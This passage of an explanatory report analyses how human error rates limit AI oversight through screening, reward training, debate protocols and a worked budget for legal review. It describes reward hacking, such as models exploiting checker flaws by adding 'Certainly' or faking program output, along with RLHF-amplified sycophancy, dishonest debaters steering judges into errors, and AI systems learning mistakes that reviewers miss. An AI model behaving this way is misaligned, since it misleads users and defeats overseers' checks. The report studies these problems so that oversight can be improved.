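which is close to F/n when F is small. For a 1% failure rate over 100 steps, this comes to 0.01%. Accepting a 10% failure rate raises the allowance only to about 0.1%.

Measured error rates are rarely this low. In the data that Xing and colleagues collected, people doing simple actions under good conditions made between 1 and 10 errors in 10,000. Questions that require interpretation have error rates of 5% to 15%, which is 500 to 1,500 times the allowance. A majority vote could reduce errors to the allowed rate if they were independent, though at an error rate of 5% it would take nine people per step. But if even one step in 1,000 misleads most people, the chain will fail about 10% of the time,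 no matter how many people vote.

### When people screen for rare harms

When a reviewer screens finished outputs, an oversight scheme can tolerate only so many harmful outputs getting through and only so many harmless ones being blocked. Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the reviewer misses 40% of the harmful ones, as spreadsheet inspectors do with errors, and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The reviewer catches 600 harmful outputs and lets 400 through. The reviewer also flags about 30,000 harmless outputs, so only about one flag in 51 is correct.

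Adding reviewers reduces the first number and increases the second. If any reviewer can block an output and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Reviewers per output | Harmful outputs that get through | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 160 | 59,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 141,000 |

At a minute per output, one reviewer would need about eight working years to check the million outputs. If five reviewers each checked every output, the work would take about 40 working years in total. The 40% miss rate may also be too low, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

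Whether 400 misses are acceptable depends on the harm each could cause. A company might accept them if each one is a rude reply, but even ten would be far too many if any one of them could let an AI system copy itself to an outside server.

An oversight scheme can tolerate a much higher miss rate if a single catch is enough. Suppose the developer shuts the system down after the first confirmed harmful output and rechecks the system's earlier work. If the reviewer misses 40% of harmful outputs and the errors are independent, an average of only 0.7 harmful outputs get through before the first catch, and the chance that the first five all get through is 1%. But if all the harmful outputs exploit the same gap in the reviewer's knowledge, the errors are not independent, and the reviewer may miss every one.

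### When judgments train a model

Many human judgments serve as training data, and no single one of them decides anything. Suppose raters compare two answers, and each rater picks the worse one with probability *e*, at random. The better answer still wins most of the votes, with an average lead of 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so

labels needed, compared with perfect raters = 1 / (1 − 2e)²

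With 10% random errors, a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels as with no errors. This rises to about 2.8 times with 20% errors and 25 times with 40%. Random errors therefore mainly increase the number of labels needed, though that number becomes enormous as the error rate approaches 50%.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. More labels will only reinforce the model's learned bias toward confident answers.

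#### Random errors

A similar rule applies when the judge marks single answers as right or wrong and training makes the approved ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning then depends on one number:

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

J is how often a checker approves right answers minus how often they approve wrong ones. It is also the denominator in the correction for an imperfect checker. If J is above zero, the model improves, and a low J mainly slows it down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The screening reviewer above has a J of 0.57. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws*, who missed 56% of flawed medical answers and wrongly flagged 8% of sound ones, has a J of 0.36. A model could still learn from that clinician's judgments if the errors were random.

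Experiments partly support this. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as J predicted. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards. They describe a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, and 76% when none did.

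However, the same review reports that another model collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. In the Python experiment, models trained at a J of 0.3 scored about 15 or 16, compared with 21 for those trained on clean rewards. In theory they would have caught up with enough training, but real training runs have a limited budget.

Noise can also increase the influence of irrelevant features. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped some of the human preference labels used to train reward models. Swapping 16% of the labels for one model, and 33% for another, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. With more swaps, the scores also followed answer length more closely.

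#### Errors a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can determine the right answer, and then made the checker err in controlled ways. These are the results for one model:

| What the checker did wrong | Accuracy after training |
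|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Rejected right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepted any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" case, the model added the word to answers that were mostly sound. Once the checker approved every answer, the model had nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy stopped rising. In the "python" case, the model learned to write text that looked like a program and make up the result. The checker that rejected right answers did little harm because the model switched to another format.

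The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. In a further test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than the checker that accepted them on both sides. The model still ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

But a model must stumble on an error before it can exploit it. A different model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw in its checker did no damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in ratings barely affected reward models, perhaps because a shift that applies to all answers leaves their order unchanged.

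A small number of reliable judgments can repair some of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one training step in ten, accuracy recovered in the cases where it had only stalled. The "python" case needed a perfect checker on every second step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend. For human oversight, this suggests spending part of the budget on a few very careful judgments instead of improving every judgment slightly.

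These experiments used automatic checkers, and human errors are less regular than a rule about one word. But people have predictable weaknesses. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the situation to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high grades, even when he or she knows they are flawed.

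Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through one such weakness, which is a preference for answers that agree with the user. They assume unlimited data, so there is no random error left. A standard reward model then gives the agreeing answer a higher score by the logarithm of the raters' odds, and training multiplies the model's own odds of agreeing accordingly:

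new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^β

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose 60% of raters, a modest majority, prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it, so the odds are 1.5. If the model agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time before training and β is 5, it will agree 65% of the time afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. On 30% to 40% of these, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the user. The test didn't measure the raters behind the reward models, so part of this bias toward agreement may have other causes.

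A label error rate alone is weak evidence about whether a dataset is safe to train on. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a public collection of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong. A developer can make up for these errors with about three times the data if they are random, but no amount of data will help if they favor solutions that merely look neat.

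### Debate with a judge who wavers

In a debate, a judge may rule on only one small part of a long argument, so a single mistake could decide the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by asking many people the same question. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. One AI system, A, carries out the review step by step. When it excludes a study as flawed, it also has to predict what share of people would call the study clearly flawed, for instance three quarters. A second system, B, can object to any one step, and human raters then judge that step alone. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins.

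The number of raters depends on how much a small change in the answers can affect the conclusion. The paper measures this with a constant *K*:

change in the final probability < K × largest change in the probability of any one answer

If K is 2, shifting every answer's probability by one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by less than two points. With a larger K, A can shift the conclusion further with small misstatements, so the raters have to detect smaller ones. Estimating a share to within five percentage points takes about 400 raters, and to within one point about 9,600, because the number of raters grows with the square of the precision. The number of judgments in the protocol therefore grows with K², but not with the length of the argument.

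The guarantee is most useful when K is small. In a chain of 100 necessary steps, K can be around 100, and checking every step would take less work. The published constants are also so large that even a K of 1 requires around 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The aim was to prove how the number of judgments grows, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

The protocol also treats what people would say on average as the truth, so if most people are wrong about a study, A wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgment is wrong on some subset of questions.

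#### Arguments that don't hang on details

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to fragile arguments. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and her opponent, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a person judges the last one. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because he can express general doubt and Alice gains little unless she can show where that doubt is misplaced.

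Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be *stable*, which means that for some fixed number ρ (rho),

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim changes

This has to hold even if the changes are correlated in the worst possible way. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favorable studies would remove the majority. If an adversary picks that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion would be wrong at most 4% of the time. In a chain of 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time.

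The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so people can confirm only those true claims that have a stable argument, but false claims still lose on average. (A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability in the first version of the proof.) The honest debater's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round, so after several rounds training would have to pick up a very small difference. The theorem still assumes that the final human judgment is right.

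### Irving's proposal for systematic errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests a way to relax that assumption. Suppose the judge gives wrong answers to at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice again argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may now choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own.

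If Alice's false claim relies on the judge's mistaken answers, an honest Bob can overwrite them. But a dishonest Bob can also overwrite correct answers to defeat a true claim. Alice can therefore win only if her argument would survive errors in any set of answers that Bob is allowed to overwrite. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob overwrites it and wins. If it needs a majority of 1,000 answers and 700 are in her favor, Bob can reduce these only to 600, so she still wins.

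To stop Bob from overwriting too much, Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate. The copy decides which answers to overwrite, and the organizers test it on a sample of questions to see how often it overwrites them. This may not be practical, since the copy has to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee would hold for realistic debaters.

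#### The error rate depends on the questions

The biggest weakness, which Irving points out himself, is that ε has no meaning until someone specifies how often each question comes up. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If the scheme asks some questions up to *R* times as often as the measured distribution does, then

error rate in the scheme ≤ R × ε

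At an R of 20, a judge's error rate can rise from 1% to 20% without the judge becoming any worse. Suppose the judge gets 10 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong. If each of those 10 comes up 20 times as often in debates, together they make up 20% of the questions asked.

This ceiling assumes the worst case, where the scheme favors exactly the questions the judge gets wrong. Training could push the questions in that direction, because a dishonest debater wins by leading the judge into mistakes. The organizers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask and measure the judge's error rate on those. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever the debaters changed.

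#### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no source of true answers. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. One is to get better answers on a sample of questions, using larger teams, more expertise and more time, and see how often the ordinary judge differs from them. This requires knowing which questions to sample, which he considers hard. The other option, which he concedes "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the scheme stops making progress on the work people want from it, then lower ε slightly.

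The first option is better, but like other expert re-judging, it will underestimate ε if the expert team shares the judge's misconception. The second option measures only how much protection a developer has the resources to provide, which may be less than the judge's errors require.

Dai also gave an example in which the rule is too strict. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program will ever stop, and ε is measured over questions about all possible programs. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. The same could happen in any narrow dispute if the organizers measure ε over a broad range of topics. Irving's reply doesn't address this example.

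### What it costs to prove a low error rate

Even when true answers exist, it takes many of them to confirm a low error rate. If a judge's real error rate were 0.1%, the chance of answering 3,000 control questions without a mistake would be

0.999^3000 = 0.05

So a perfect score on about 3,000 questions supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the number of questions is about 3 divided by the rate:

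| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed with no errors | Questions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

At a minute each, 3,000 questions take 50 hours, and the 30,000 needed for a chain of 100 steps take 500 hours. A judge also needs an error rate well below the limit to pass reliably. Someone with a real error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake.

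The answer key has to be even more accurate than the judge. In the test sets that Northcutt and colleagues audited, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. A key of that quality would contain about 100 wrong answers in 3,000, so a perfect judge would seem to fail about 100 times.

A perfect score also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. A judge might always be wrong about one unusual kind of question that makes up 0.05% of the mix. There is a 22% chance that none of the 3,000 controls would be of that kind. If debaters then make half of their questions that kind, the judge will be wrong at least half the time. To guarantee a rate below 0.1% when R could be as high as 20, the measured rate would have to be below 0.005%, which takes 60,000 controls.

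### A worked budget

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write 100-sentence legal arguments, and a single false sentence makes an argument's conclusion wrong. The company wants lawyers to flag the false sentence in at least 99% of flawed arguments, and to raise no false alarm in at least 90% of sound ones. The lawyer in *FindTheFlaws* missed 18% of flawed sentences and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. These rates are probably too low, because the test left out disputed sentences.

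If the lawyers decide each sentence by majority vote, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Lawyers per sentence | False sentence missed | Sound arguments with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 98% |
| 3 | 9% | 37% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% |
| 11 | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

Eleven lawyers meet both targets, at a cost of 1,100 judgments per argument. Nine would just fall short.

But the lawyers will share some errors. Measurements for lawyers are hard to find, so the best guide is the error consistency in other tasks, which was 0.07 for missed letters in simulated scans and 0.36 for irrelevant studies that screeners wrongly kept. Suppose that everyone misses certain false sentences and that all other misses are independent. An error consistency of 0.07 would then mean that everyone misses 1.5% of the false sentences, and 0.36 would mean 7.3%. Both figures exceed the 1% budget, so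 no number of lawyers could meet it. By the same reasoning, 25% to 77% of sound arguments would contain at least one sentence that everyone wrongly flags.

The company could instead ask for robust arguments, in which the conclusion could be wrong only if at least 10 of the 100 sentences were false. A single lawyer would flag about 4 sentences in a sound argument and about 12 in one with 10 false sentences. If the company rejects any argument with 7 or more flags, it will catch 99.5% of the bad ones and reject 11% of the sound ones. That almost meets the original targets with 100 judgments instead of 1,100.

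This budget still assumes that the AI system's mistakes are no harder to spot than the ones in the test. If training on human approval raised the lawyer's miss rate from 18% to 42%, an increase as large as Wen and colleagues found on reading questions, the company would accept 11% of the bad arguments instead of 0.5%. If the system learned to make mainly mistakes that lawyers overlook, and the miss rate reached 90%, a bad argument would receive about 4.6 flags on average and a sound one 4, too small a difference for the company to tell them apart.
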